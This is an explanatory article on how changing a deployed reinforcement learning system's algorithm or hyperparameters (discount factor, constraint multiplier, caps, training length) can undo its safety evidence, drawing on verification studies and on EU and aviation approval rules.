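# Changing the algorithm or hyperparameters of a deployed reinforcement learning system: what happens to its safety case

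## What is certified in a reinforcement learning system and what a developer can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers have used it to control robots, balloons and fusion experiments, ride-hailing companies use it to match drivers with passengers, and AI developers use it to train language models. Where a bad decision could hurt someone, the developer has to show before release that the system is safe enough, and the evidence describes the system as it was then. If the developer later replaces the learning algorithm or changes a setting and retrains, the new system may score as well as the old one and still do something dangerous that the old one never did. How much of the original evidence still applies depends on what it was evidence of and what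 the developer changed.

### How the learning works

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) uses the small example of a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. The vehicle has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, keep out of eight unsafe zones and avoid one obstacle. At each step it receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and these readings are its state. It then takes an action, which is a speed for each wheel. The reward for the step increases with how much closer the vehicle has just moved to the goal, with 0.1 subtracted if it is in an unsafe zone and 10 subtracted if it hits the obstacle. The policy, the function that picks an action for each state, is here a neural network with 48 inputs and two outputs.

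A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns experience and reward into a policy. Its objective is to maximize the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, rather than the reward of a single step. Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. If a collision has a reward of −10, a collision 50 steps ahead contributes about −6 to the return when γ is 0.99, but only about −0.05 when γ is 0.9.

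Training is a loop in which the vehicle drives and the algorithm records the states, actions and rewards, then adjusts the network to make actions with a high estimated return more likely. Imrie and colleagues planned to start with 500 of these practice runs. The loop does not forbid any action. A collision deducts ten points, so a policy that maximises return will take a shorter route with some risk of collision if that route gains enough reward. Safety therefore needs to be stated separately from the reward.

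### What a developer can set

The training configuration consists of the algorithm, its settings, the reward, the network design and the training environment. A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses and the program does not learn. The table lists the parts that matter most for later changes.

| Part of the configuration | What it does |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Sets how far each update moves the network's parameters. |
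| Discount factor | Sets how much a distant reward or penalty counts in the present decision. |
| Exploration | Sets how often, or how far, the system departs from its current best action in training, and so which situations it meets at all. |
| Batch size | Sets how many recorded steps the algorithm averages over for one update; small batches give noisier updates. |
| Constraint multiplier | Weighs safety violations against reward; some training methods adjust it as they go, and the developer then chooses its starting value and how fast it moves. |
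| KL penalty | Charges a language model for drifting away from the outputs of a reference model (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ). |
| Network design | Fixes the number and shape of the layers, and with them the range of policies that training can reach. |
| Seed | Fixes the random choices of one training run, such as the starting parameters and the practice situations. |

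The seed is the odd one out, because no developer expects it to matter. Yet the same configuration with another seed gives another policy.

### Frozen policies and systems that keep learning

Most reinforcement learning systems stop learning when they enter service. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix" and cite as examples the policies that controlled stratospheric balloons and tokamaks (experimental fusion reactors). The agent in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, also learns in a simulator and then applies a fixed policy to live traffic data during a trial. When the policy is fixed, a hyperparameter edit has no effect until the next retraining, which gives the developer a natural point to stop and test.

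Other systems keep learning after deployment. Lyft deployed a ride-matching system in 2021 that updates its estimates from the outcomes of its own matches, so a new learning rate would take effect at the next update. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day, learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, and Behdin and colleagues report that its update cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Each Cursor model stays fixed while in use, but a developer's change still reaches users the same day, and any safety test has to fit within the cycle.

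A single hyperparameter can determine whether a system's policy becomes fixed or keeps changing. Behdin and colleagues describe a small network whose step size (or learning rate) shrinks over time. The policy keeps changing unless the step size reaches zero, at which point learning stops.

Researchers disagree about whether a system that keeps learning after deployment is safer than one with a fixed policy. Bragg and Habli (2018) point out in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that a learning system may come to make different decisions, which undermines a safety argument based on predictions about the current program. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy also becomes less reliable as the world changes, for example when joints wear or demand shifts, until someone intervenes. They are right that evidence about a fixed policy becomes outdated, but this doesn't show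 that evidence about a learning system stays valid any longer. They themselves advise practitioners to monitor safety constraints continuously and keep a fallback policy ready.

### What a safety property can demand

A safety property is a precise statement of what the system must not do, or may do only below a stated rate. The form that sounds strictest rules out any unsafe action in a list of states. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead that can go forward, left or right. The network scores the three actions, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. The property holds only if "forward" never scores highest for the nominal sensor reading or any reading within a stated noise margin of it.

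Another form puts a limit on the probability of failure. Imrie and colleagues allow their vehicle to collide on at most 10% of missions.

Most safe-training methods set a budget for expected cost. For example, each unsafe step might add one point, and the total, averaged over many runs, has to stay within the budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a budget of 25 points for runs of up to 1,000 steps. Budgets are common because they can be included in the training objective. The methods maximise J_R − λ(J_C − d), where J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected cost, d the budget and λ the constraint multiplier, which rises while the estimated cost is over budget.

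Meeting the budget does not rule out unsafe actions. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has a mean cost of 10, which is within the budget of 25, but one run in ten goes badly wrong. A policy that takes exactly one unsafe step in every run has a mean cost of 1, so it meets the budget but breaks the ban on unsafe actions every time. On one navigation task, policies trained with CPO (constrained policy optimisation, a standard safe-training algorithm) had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their runs averaged 139.

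A developer can choose the costs so that the budget does imply a limit on failures. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a run has T+1 steps and the tolerable failure probability is δ. An unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T+1), a safe step costs −δ/(T+1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. The subtracted amounts add up to δ over a run, so the condition caps the expected number of unsafe steps at δ. Since every failed run contains at least one unsafe step, the probability of failure cannot exceed δ either. But a policy can meet the failure limit and still break the budget. If it fails on a fraction δ of its runs and stays unsafe for ten steps each time, its expected number of unsafe steps is ten times the cap. The guarantee is also exact only without discounting. When the discount factor γ is below 1, the failure probability can exceed δ by an amount that grows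 with 1 − γ, unless the developer tightens the budget. Lowering γ can therefore weaken the safety guarantee even when the safety requirement is unchanged.

A limit on every mission is easily confused with a limit on the average. One requirement for the delivery vehicle is that it will not spend longer than 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone, which reads as a rule for every mission. The test results give an average of 15.94 timesteps per mission, and Imrie and colleagues take the requirement as satisfied, but many missions could still have exceeded 20.

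A ban on unsafe actions in listed states also does not make the other forms redundant, because it covers one decision at a time and only the states somebody thought to list. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still collide because errors build up over a long run. Ruling that out requires a property about whole trajectories and a model of how the environment responds.

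### What "certified" can mean

People call a system certified on the basis of very different kinds of evidence. A formal proof is the narrowest and strongest kind. A program called a verifier examines the network and either finds an input that breaks the property or shows that none exists, though coarser methods may end without an answer. The proof covers only that network, the stated inputs and the stated property. In the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

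A statistical bound comes from test runs and covers only the tested policy in situations like those in the test. In an independent check of the delivery vehicle, the verification team counted collisions in 5.4% of 500 random trials. The upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval for that result is near 8%, so the trials support the 10% limit. The developers measured a success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials, which met the requirement of at least 60%, but the interval runs from roughly 57% to 63%, so they could not exclude a true rate below the requirement. When the verification team started the vehicle close to the obstacle, success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the design went back for more work.

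A regulator approves a product for its intended use. The devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's list *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* have passed a review of overall safety and effectiveness, which is a broader but less exact judgement than one about a single property of a network. The developer's own safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Imrie and colleagues propose a method for producing one, in which a separate verification team uses a test plan that the developers do not see.

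Very few reinforcement learning systems in service hold a formal proof or a regulator's approval. An exact count does not seem to exist, and the FDA's list cannot supply one, since the agency compiles it mainly by searching for AI-related terms and does not claim that it is complete. Marzari and colleagues describe the lack of rigorous guarantees as the thing that keeps deployment in high-stakes settings limited. In European aviation the AI-specific route to approval is still under construction:

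- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency extended its draft AI guidance to reinforcement learning only in the version on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.
- The agency's first proposed AI rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.
- The planned industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, will at first cover only frozen models that learned from labelled examples, as the trade publication The Air Current describes it. EUROCAE, one of the two bodies writing it, has set June 2027 as the target for a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

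The evidence for the systems that run at scale comes from their developers' own measurements. Lyft alternated between policies in live service before its global rollout, and Cursor reported a 28% higher acceptance rate for its suggestions. Behdin and colleagues mention no proof or approval for either system. Ride matches and code suggestions may not need one, although a medical device or an aircraft would.

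### Evidence about a policy and evidence about a process

The 500 trials of the delivery vehicle are evidence about only one policy, the network the team tested. If the developers retrain with the same algorithm and hyperparameters but a new seed, they get a different network and have to test it again. A formal proof has the same limit, because it covers only the parameters of the network that the verifier examined.

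Evidence about a process concerns the policies that a training procedure may produce. For example, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, every policy the algorithm selects for execution, and the one it returns at the end, keeps its expected cost within the limit. This guarantee does not require testing each policy, but it depends on the theorem's assumptions, and individual runs can still exceed the limit because only the expected cost is bounded. A developer without a theorem can gather weaker evidence of the same kind by training many policies from one configuration with different seeds and reporting how many satisfy the property.

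A frozen system can enter service on evidence about its policy alone. A system that keeps learning needs other evidence too, because its policy keeps changing after the team tests it. When a developer changes the algorithm or a hyperparameter and retrains, a new policy replaces the old one, and the evidence about the old policy no longer applies. Evidence about the learning process may still apply, provided that the new configuration satisfies the assumptions behind that evidence.

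## How a new algorithm or hyperparameter changes behaviour that was certified

Changing a setting can break a safety property even when training works as it should. The discount factor is the simplest case, because in a small example a reader can work out the best policy by hand before and after the change.

### The discount factor and the price of a shortcut

Suppose a delivery vehicle can reach its goal by two routes. The short route takes 4 steps and has a 5% chance of a crash, while the safe route takes 10 steps and has none. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, a crash earns −1, and there are no other rewards. The short route's average reward is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, received after 4 steps, so with a discount factor of γ its value is 0.90 × γ⁴. The safe route's value is γ¹⁰. The safe route therefore has the higher value only if γ⁶ is greater than 0.90, which means γ must be above about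 0.983.

When γ is 0.99, the safe route is worth 0.904 and the short one 0.865, so the best policy takes the safe route and never crashes. Lowering γ to 0.98 changes these values to 0.817 and 0.830, so the best policy takes the short route and crashes on 5% of its trips. The reward, the algorithm and the environment have not changed. The new policy looks like an improvement because it arrives in less than half the time and has a higher return than the old policy when γ is 0.98. A reviewer would find no bug, because the new policy is the correct solution to the new objective.

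In this example the best policy takes the shortcut whenever the crash risk is below (1 − γ⁶)/2, which is about 2.9% when γ is 0.99 and about 5.7% when γ is 0.98. A discount factor of 0.99 is not safe in itself, because the vehicle would have taken the short route under the old setting too if it led to a crash on 1% of trips. The developer could offset the change with a larger crash penalty, about 1.3 instead of 1 when γ is 0.98 and about 8.4 when γ is 0.9. But those penalties fit only this pair of routes, and a real environment has many.

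Real training is also less exact than this calculation, because a learning algorithm estimates values from noisy samples. At 0.98 the two routes differ in value by only 0.013, so an error of 0.02 in the estimate can reverse the choice. Some seeds would therefore give the safe route and others the short one.

Lowering the discount factor can also loosen a cost limit, because many constrained methods discount costs as well as rewards. Suppose a vehicle spends a quarter of its steps in an unsafe zone and incurs a cost of one point for each of those steps. Over a long run, its discounted cost is about 0.25/(1 − γ), which is 25 when γ is 0.99 and 12.5 when γ is 0.98. If the limit stays at 25, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.98 lets the vehicle spend half its steps in the unsafe zone, instead of a quarter, and still meet the limit.

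### How the constraint multiplier rises and falls

Most methods adjust the constraint multiplier λ after each round of training with the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit)),

where η is the multiplier's own step size. The penalty grows while the policy is over the limit and shrinks while it is under. The rule appears in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a software library for safe reinforcement learning, along with a warning to developers. A large starting value or step size may lead to a low reward, and a small one may lead to a policy that breaks the limit.

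A toy model shows why. In it, the limit is 25 and training with multiplier λ gives a policy with a cost of 45 − 20λ, so the cost is exactly at the limit when λ = 1. The table follows the rule from a starting value of λ = 0.

| Step size η | Cost of successive policies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 45, 43, 41.2, 39.6, 38.1, … | Stays over the limit and comes within one point of it after 29 updates |
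| 0.05 | 45, 25, 25, 25, … | Reaches the limit after one update |
| 0.09 | 45, 9, 37.8, 14.8, 33.2, … | Swings between unsafe and overcautious, less each time |
| 0.1 | 45, 5, 45, 5, … | Never settles |

In the last row, the average cost is exactly at the limit of 25, but every second policy exceeds the limit by 20 points. A developer who looked only at the average over training would see no violation. The deployed policy has a cost of either 45 or 5, depending on the update at which training stops.

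The starting value of λ matters most when the step size η is small. If λ starts at 2 and η is 0.005, the costs are 5, 7, 8.8 and so on. The policy stays under the limit but earns less reward than the limit allows, and it remains overcautious if training ends early.

Many implementations also cap the multiplier. In this model, a cap of 0.5 keeps the cost at 35 however long training continues. A change elsewhere in the system can also make an adequate cap too low. If the developer doubles every reward, the same multiplier has half as much weight relative to the reward, the cost becomes 45 − 10λ, and meeting the limit now requires a multiplier of 2. A cap of 1.5 was high enough before the change, but afterwards it leaves the cost at 30.

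The toy model is too favourable in assuming that the policy responds to a new multiplier at once. If the cost instead reflects the multiplier from one update earlier, the step size of 0.05, which was ideal in the table, makes the cost cycle endlessly through 45, 45, 25, 5, 5 and 25. Anything that slows the policy's response can have this effect, including a lower learning rate for the policy. Convergence proofs for the method assume that the policy adapts much faster than the multiplier, so a developer who lowers the policy's learning rate without changing η comes closer to violating that assumption.

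Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain the delay in control-engineering terms. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past violations. It therefore keeps growing until the cost drops below the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast, and only then begins to shrink. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, say the same lag causes unsafe behaviour while λ is small and excessive caution once it has grown large.

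### What happened when researchers varied the multiplier

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured these effects on four simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that restricts how much each update can change the policy. In the first experiment they held the multiplier fixed and tried 25 values per task. The value that brought the cost to the limit differed between tasks, and the return fell as the multiplier rose above it. A developer therefore cannot reuse a good value from one task on another.

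When the update rule set the multiplier instead, starting from 0.001 with a step size of 0.035, the final results matched those of the best fixed value on two tasks and beat them on the other two. But during training the reward rose first, and the cost came down only later. After a run first met the cost limit, it exceeded the limit again for between 20.8% and 47.3% of the time steps, depending on the task.

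One remedy is to adjust the multiplier according to the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is rising, as well as the sum of past violations. This is called PID (proportional–integral–derivative) control, and industrial controllers have long used it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced it to safe reinforcement learning and reported better performance and less sensitivity to hyperparameters.

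Spoor and colleagues got mixed results on four tasks from a PID version without the derivative term. Compared with the plain rule, it cut the share of time over the limit from 44.7% to 17.3% on Circle1, with almost the same best return (47.82 against 46.99), and from 20.8% to 2.2% on Push1. The share rose slightly on Button1, from 24.4% to 26.6%, and on Goal1 training never got within the limit. They used the same PID settings for all four tasks, so other settings might have done better on Goal1. But a developer who replaced the plain rule with these settings would have improved safety on Circle1 and Push1 but would never have met the limit on Goal1.

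These percentages describe training, but a frozen system uses only one policy from the run. Spoor and colleagues suggest selecting the best-performing policy found during training instead of the last one. The deployed system then avoids the swings, provided the developer tests the selected policy itself.

The cap on the multiplier had a larger effect in a study of offline learning, in which the algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) use a method that chooses among five multiplier values between zero and the cap, instead of the update rule above. It favours the larger values while the estimated cost is too high. They repeated the training with caps of 2, 5 and 10 on eight simulated tasks. In the table, a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit, and the number in brackets is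 the reward on the benchmark's scale.

| Task | Cap of 2 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneCircle | 13.32 (0.79) | 0.23 (0.49) | 0.00 (0.37) |
| CarCircle | 8.07 (0.75) | 0.11 (0.66) | 0.00 (0.57) |
| BallCircle | 7.20 (0.82) | 0.06 (0.62) | 0.01 (0.58) |
| DroneRun | 1.93 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.32) | 0.38 (0.33) |
| AntRun | 1.16 (0.34) | 0.14 (0.33) | 0.27 (0.20) |
| AntCircle | 0.25 (0.58) | 0.00 (0.48) | 0.04 (0.41) |
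| CarRun | 0.06 (0.97) | 0.02 (0.96) | 0.00 (0.95) |
| BallRun | 0.00 (0.28) | 0.00 (0.25) | 0.00 (0.25) |

With a cap of 2, the drone in DroneCircle had a cost more than 13 times the limit and the highest reward in its row. A developer who lowered the cap from 5 to 2 and watched only the reward would have seen it rise from 0.49 to 0.79. In AntRun, the reward barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.34, while the cost rose from well inside the limit to just outside it.

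The averages cover only three seeds and can hide a failure. For DroneRun with a cap of 5, the configuration passes on average, with a mean cost of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, one of the three policies must have had a cost of about twice the limit and the other two almost none.

Chemingui and colleagues also trained on DroneCircle with the multiplier fixed at each of five values, from zero upwards. The costs were 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0.00 and 0.00 times the limit. The first increase in the multiplier barely reduced the cost and the second removed most of it, unlike the straight-line response in the toy model. The effect of a small change therefore depends on the old setting.

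How often the multiplier is updated also matters on some tasks. Updating it every 100 policy training steps instead of every 10 raised the average cost from 0.23 to 4.87 on DroneCircle and from 0.68 to 3.72 on DroneRun. The cost stayed within the limit on the other six tasks.

### Why equal scores can hide different behaviour

The multiplier acts on a quantity that the developer measures, but a new learning algorithm can also change what the policy does in situations that hardly affect any measured average.

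The expected return weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose two policies behave identically except in one situation that arises on one mission in 10,000. There, the first policy reaches its goal and gets a reward of 1, while the second crashes and gets −1. Their expected returns differ by only 0.0002. A test of 1,000 missions has less than a one in ten chance of including that situation, so the two policies would probably get the same score.

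Training is also weighted towards common situations. In these, the algorithm receives plenty of evidence about which action yields the most reward, and any competent algorithm will learn much the same choices. In a rare situation it receives little or no evidence, so the network's action is a by-product of parameters that training fitted to other situations. That action depends on the starting parameters, the order in which experience arrived and how the algorithm turned that experience into updates. A new algorithm changes the last two. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a policy that has learned to stay clear of obstacles no longer generates examples of being close to one.

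Algorithms that earn the same reward can differ widely in safety. In tests by Chemingui and colleagues, two older methods, CPQ and CDT, both earned a reward of 0.71 on CarCircle, a standard task, after training on the same recorded data. CPQ, which treats actions missing from the data as risky, had a cost of zero. CDT, which predicts actions from a target return and a target cost, had a cost of 1.58 times the limit.

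The worst cases can also get worse while the average improves. *Saute RL* (2022) compares six algorithms on a simulated car task, and three of them had the same mean task score of 2.91. Their mean safety costs were 16.75 for CPO, 16.65 for a second algorithm with the plain multiplier rule, and 13.72 for the PID version. The cost that only 1% of results exceeded was 73 for CPO, 64 for the plain rule and 83 for PID. Switching from the plain rule to PID would therefore have kept the mean score and lowered the mean cost, but raised the cost in the worst cases.

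No algorithm is the safest everywhere. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with several types of simulated robot, methods with a constraint multiplier were generally the safest. Methods related to CPO earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained training but were less safe, particularly on robots with many joints and sensors. On robot arms, however, the multiplier methods had trouble earning any reward, while methods that pass each proposed action through a separate correction step did well on both reward and safety. The effect of changing the algorithm on one robot is therefore weak evidence of what the same change would do on another.

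### The 780 navigation policies

All of these comparisons rely on test runs, which can miss a rare situation. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) avoided that problem by using a verifier, which searches every input within stated ranges. The study is four years old and its networks are tiny, but it clearly shows that a success rate can reveal little about safety.

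The robot was a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled machine common in research. It had no map, and its network received only seven distance readings, spaced 30 degrees apart, and the direction and distance of the target. At each step it moved forward 5 centimetres or turned 30 degrees left or right. The reward grew as the robot approached the target, with a bonus of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for a collision.

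The researchers trained policies in simulation with three algorithms:

- DDQN (double deep Q-network) estimates the future return of each action and picks the highest. It learns from a store of past steps, which in this study held 5,000 entries.
- Reinforce adjusts the probability of each action according to the rewards of complete runs.
- PPO also adjusts probabilities, but uses a second network to judge each action and limits the size of each change.

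The study trained each of the three algorithms with 52 seeds and kept five versions of the network per seed, saved after different amounts of training. This gave 260 policies per algorithm and 780 in all. Every policy had a success rate of at least 96% during training, so on that measure there was no reason to prefer one to another.

The verifier then checked six properties of each policy. Three forbid the robot from driving forward when an obstacle is less than 18.5 centimetres away, straight ahead or slightly to one side, and another direction is free. The other three forbid it from turning on the spot forever, either by alternating right and left or by circling in one direction. The table gives the number of policies that broke each property.

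| Behaviour found by the verifier | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at an obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Drives at an obstacle to the front left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Drives at an obstacle to the front right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one of these collisions | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Alternates right and left turns forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Circles left forever | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
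| Circles right forever | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 could drive into an obstacle that they had room to avoid. Only two policies, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks, and even those two behaved differently. One would move forward with an obstacle a little over 0.42 metres ahead, while the other never did so with an obstacle closer than 0.88 metres. Amir and colleagues confirmed on a physical robot that policies that failed the checks misbehaved.

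PPO had the fewest collision violations, but it produced more policies that alternate between turns forever than Reinforce did. A developer who switched from Reinforce to PPO would probably have reduced the first hazard and increased the second, with no visible change in the success rate.

The amount of training is also a hyperparameter, and developers change it without much thought. A longer training run could remove a property that the policy had already acquired. In 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO, a policy met one of the circling properties and a later version from the same seed broke it.

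For the two circling properties, the table counts only the checks that finished. Each circling check covers 12 consecutive decisions, and many hit the 12-hour time limit. About half of the circling checks on DDQN policies ended without an answer, compared with 13% of those on PPO policies. So changing the algorithm can also affect whether the developer can repeat a proof, even when the network keeps the same size and shape.

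Tests that take less computation than verification can rank the algorithms wrongly. The researchers ran a gradient attack on the same policies, a search that starts from one input and repeatedly nudges it towards a failure. Across the three collision properties, it found 405 violations in the DDQN policies and 671 in the Reinforce policies, which makes DDQN look much safer. The verifier found 765 and 761, so the two were about equally unsafe, and the attack had missed more of the DDQN violations. If a developer changes the algorithm and the same test then reports fewer failures, the new policy may be safer, or the test may be worse at finding its failures.

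The study has several limits as evidence about changing an algorithm or its hyperparameters. Each hidden layer had 16 neurons, a size the researchers chose partly to speed up verification, and all the policies controlled one type of robot. Each algorithm had a single set of hyperparameters, so the results cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of its settings. For example, DDQN might have done better with a larger store of past steps. The discount factor was 0.99 throughout, so the study did not test its influence. The 260 policies per algorithm came from only 52 seeds, so they are not 260 independent samples.

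A policy has a violation if it acts unsafely on at least one input, regardless of how many such inputs exist or how often the robot would meet them. The researchers counted a collision only if the network's score for "forward" beat the other scores by a set margin, which they chose separately for each algorithm because the scores have different scales. The exact gap between PPO and the others partly depends on those margins. Removing them could only have added violations, so the finding that nearly all the policies had a hidden fault would still hold.

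### Changes that made little difference

Some changes to the settings had almost no effect. In the cap experiment, BallRun and CarRun stayed far below the cost limit at every cap value. A cap matters only when the task needs a higher multiplier than the cap allows, and a small multiplier was evidently enough on these tasks. Chemingui and colleagues also varied the number of multiplier values their method could choose from (2, 5 or 10), and the average cost never exceeded 0.28 of the limit on the six tasks they tested.

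The same study also replaced the underlying learning algorithm on four tasks but kept the multiplier scheme. The average cost was at most 23% of the limit with the first algorithm and at most 10% with the second, and the reward fell slightly. So changing the algorithm need not push the average cost over the limit, at least when the part of the training that enforces the limit stays the same. The test did not cover rare situations, where the navigation study found most of the problems.

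Other researchers have tried to remove the sensitivity by design, but the evidence on PID control is mixed. Stooke and colleagues reported that it was robust. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between the PID and plain rules, even after considerable tuning, and Spoor and colleagues' PID settings failed outright on Goal1.

Newer methods address the multiplier's lag more directly. Belouadah and colleagues add a second penalty that applies only while the cost exceeds the limit, so correction can begin before the multiplier catches up. They scale this penalty by how steeply the cost responds to changes in the network, to avoid overshooting. Zhang and colleagues start with a target near the current cost and gradually tighten it towards the real limit, while a separate estimate of outside disturbances corrects the multiplier. They also derive a minimum value for one of the settings,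 which reduces trial and error, and report up to 74% fewer violations. The method in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, and it met the cost limit on every task in its evaluation.

These results come from the inventors' own simulations, and most of them concern average costs or violations during training. The methods may well make later hyperparameter changes less risky. But adopting one for a system already in service changes the learning algorithm, and the first policy it produces could differ from the old one in the rare situations that an average cost does not reveal.

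## Deciding whether the change needs a new approval

A retrained policy can score as well as the old one but lack a safety property the old one had. Developers and regulators therefore need a way to decide whether an existing approval covers a changed system, often before anyone has tested the new policy. One proposal from aviation research is to sort changes by type. Under EU law, the decision depends on whether a change affects compliance, and the FDA lets manufacturers get specific changes authorized in advance.

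### Ranking changes by kind

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, divide updates into four kinds, which they list in decreasing order of magnitude:

- A core modification changes the learning algorithm, the hyperparameters, or the set of states or actions.
- Transfer learning brings in knowledge from outside to make the system learn faster or cope with more situations.
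- Retraining updates the network's weights, so the policy may act differently in situations it already handled.
- Extended training adds new situations and leaves the earlier behaviour unaltered.

The developer's duty after an update depends on how critical the system is. Ribeiro and colleagues set the criticality level by the worst foreseeable outcome and by how much authority the system has compared with its human user. An applicant who is unsure of the level has to assume the higher one.

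| Level | Worst foreseeable outcome | Duty after an update |
|---|---|---|
| D (minor) | Smaller safety margins, which a human operator can make up for | Declare that the update will not hinder any existing function |
| C (major) | Less efficient operations, discomfort or a few injuries | Run extensive robustness tests over the expected range of operations |
| B (hazardous) | Loss of safe operation or control, possibly with deaths | Certify again after retraining; certify extended training separately if existing functions demonstrably stay the same |
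| A (catastrophic) | Loss of safe operation or control, possibly with many deaths | Certify again after any change |

The same edit can therefore require very different amounts of work. A developer who lowers the discount factor of a level D scheduling aid has to sign a declaration, while one who does so in a level A flight controller has to restart the whole certification. The declaration is weak evidence, since a developer who has only compared scores could sign it in good faith and be wrong. At level D, the scheme relies on the human operator to catch the error.

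The ranking defines a core modification by what the developer does, but extended training by its result, namely that earlier behaviour stays the same. Nobody can know before testing whether it will, because a neural network uses the same parameters for old and new situations. In 32 cases in the navigation study by Amir and colleagues, further training broke a circling property that an earlier version had met. A developer at level B who wants the lighter treatment for extended training must first prove that the update has not changed earlier behaviour.

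The order also reflects how much of the system the developer alters, which is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. For example, raising the discount factor from 0.990 to 0.991 counts as a core modification, while training the same configuration in a very different simulator counts only as retraining, although it could change the policy far more.

### What level B requires after a core modification

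The level B rule covers retraining and extended training but does not mention core modifications or transfer learning. Each level above D adds to the duties of the levels below it, so on a literal reading, a developer at level B who replaced the algorithm would only have to run the level C tests and make the level D declaration. Replacing the algorithm would then take less work than retraining with the old one, which makes no sense when the scheme ranks core modifications as the largest changes.

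The gap hardly matters for a frozen policy, because a new algorithm or hyperparameter can change the policy only through retraining, and retraining at level B already requires a new certification. Ribeiro and colleagues treat a retrained model in safety-critical areas as a new model that needs its own certificate, because retraining can redefine the weights that link inputs to actions. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to a policy from a different algorithm.

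The rule is harder to apply to a system that keeps learning, because a new learning rate takes effect at the next routine update, without separate retraining. The decision then has to rest on the scheme's ranking of changes, which places a core modification above retraining, so the modification needs a new certificate if retraining does. An applicant at level B should therefore plan for full certification after a core modification, and a regulator adopting the scheme should write this into the rule.

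A new algorithm can also change other requirements in the scheme. Some algorithms store a separate value for every state and action in a table, and for these level B requires a full analysis of which state leads to which action. Neural networks handle too many states for that analysis, so level B restricts them to combinations of states and actions that the applicant has tested. An applicant who replaced a table with a network could no longer rely on the full analysis and would have to limit the system to tested combinations.

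The scheme is an academic proposal without legal force. Ribeiro and colleagues call it an initial framework and hope to refine it with regulators. They say their next step is to test it on applications that are close to completion.

EASA's earlier guidance covered only supervised learning. The agency has since drafted an extension to reinforcement learning, but European aviation still has no AI-specific rule in force for when a changed reinforcement learning system needs a new approval.

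### The EU test for a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines the changes that upset this assessment, and the current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A change made after release is a substantial modification if both of these conditions hold:

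- The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it alters the intended purpose.

According to the Act's explanation on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, the provider should treat the modified system as a new one and assess it again.

A provider can avoid a new approval by having planned the change or by showing that it doesn't affect compliance. For an unplanned hyperparameter edit, only tests can show whether compliance is affected, so the provider has to test the new policy before classifying the change. The EU AI Act is unclear about how certain the provider must be. Article 3(23) covers changes that do affect compliance, while the recital covers any change that may affect it. Under the recital, almost every new discount factor would count as a substantial modification. Recitals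 guide the interpretation of EU law but aren't binding, so the article should prevail, although a cautious provider would treat an untested edit as substantial.

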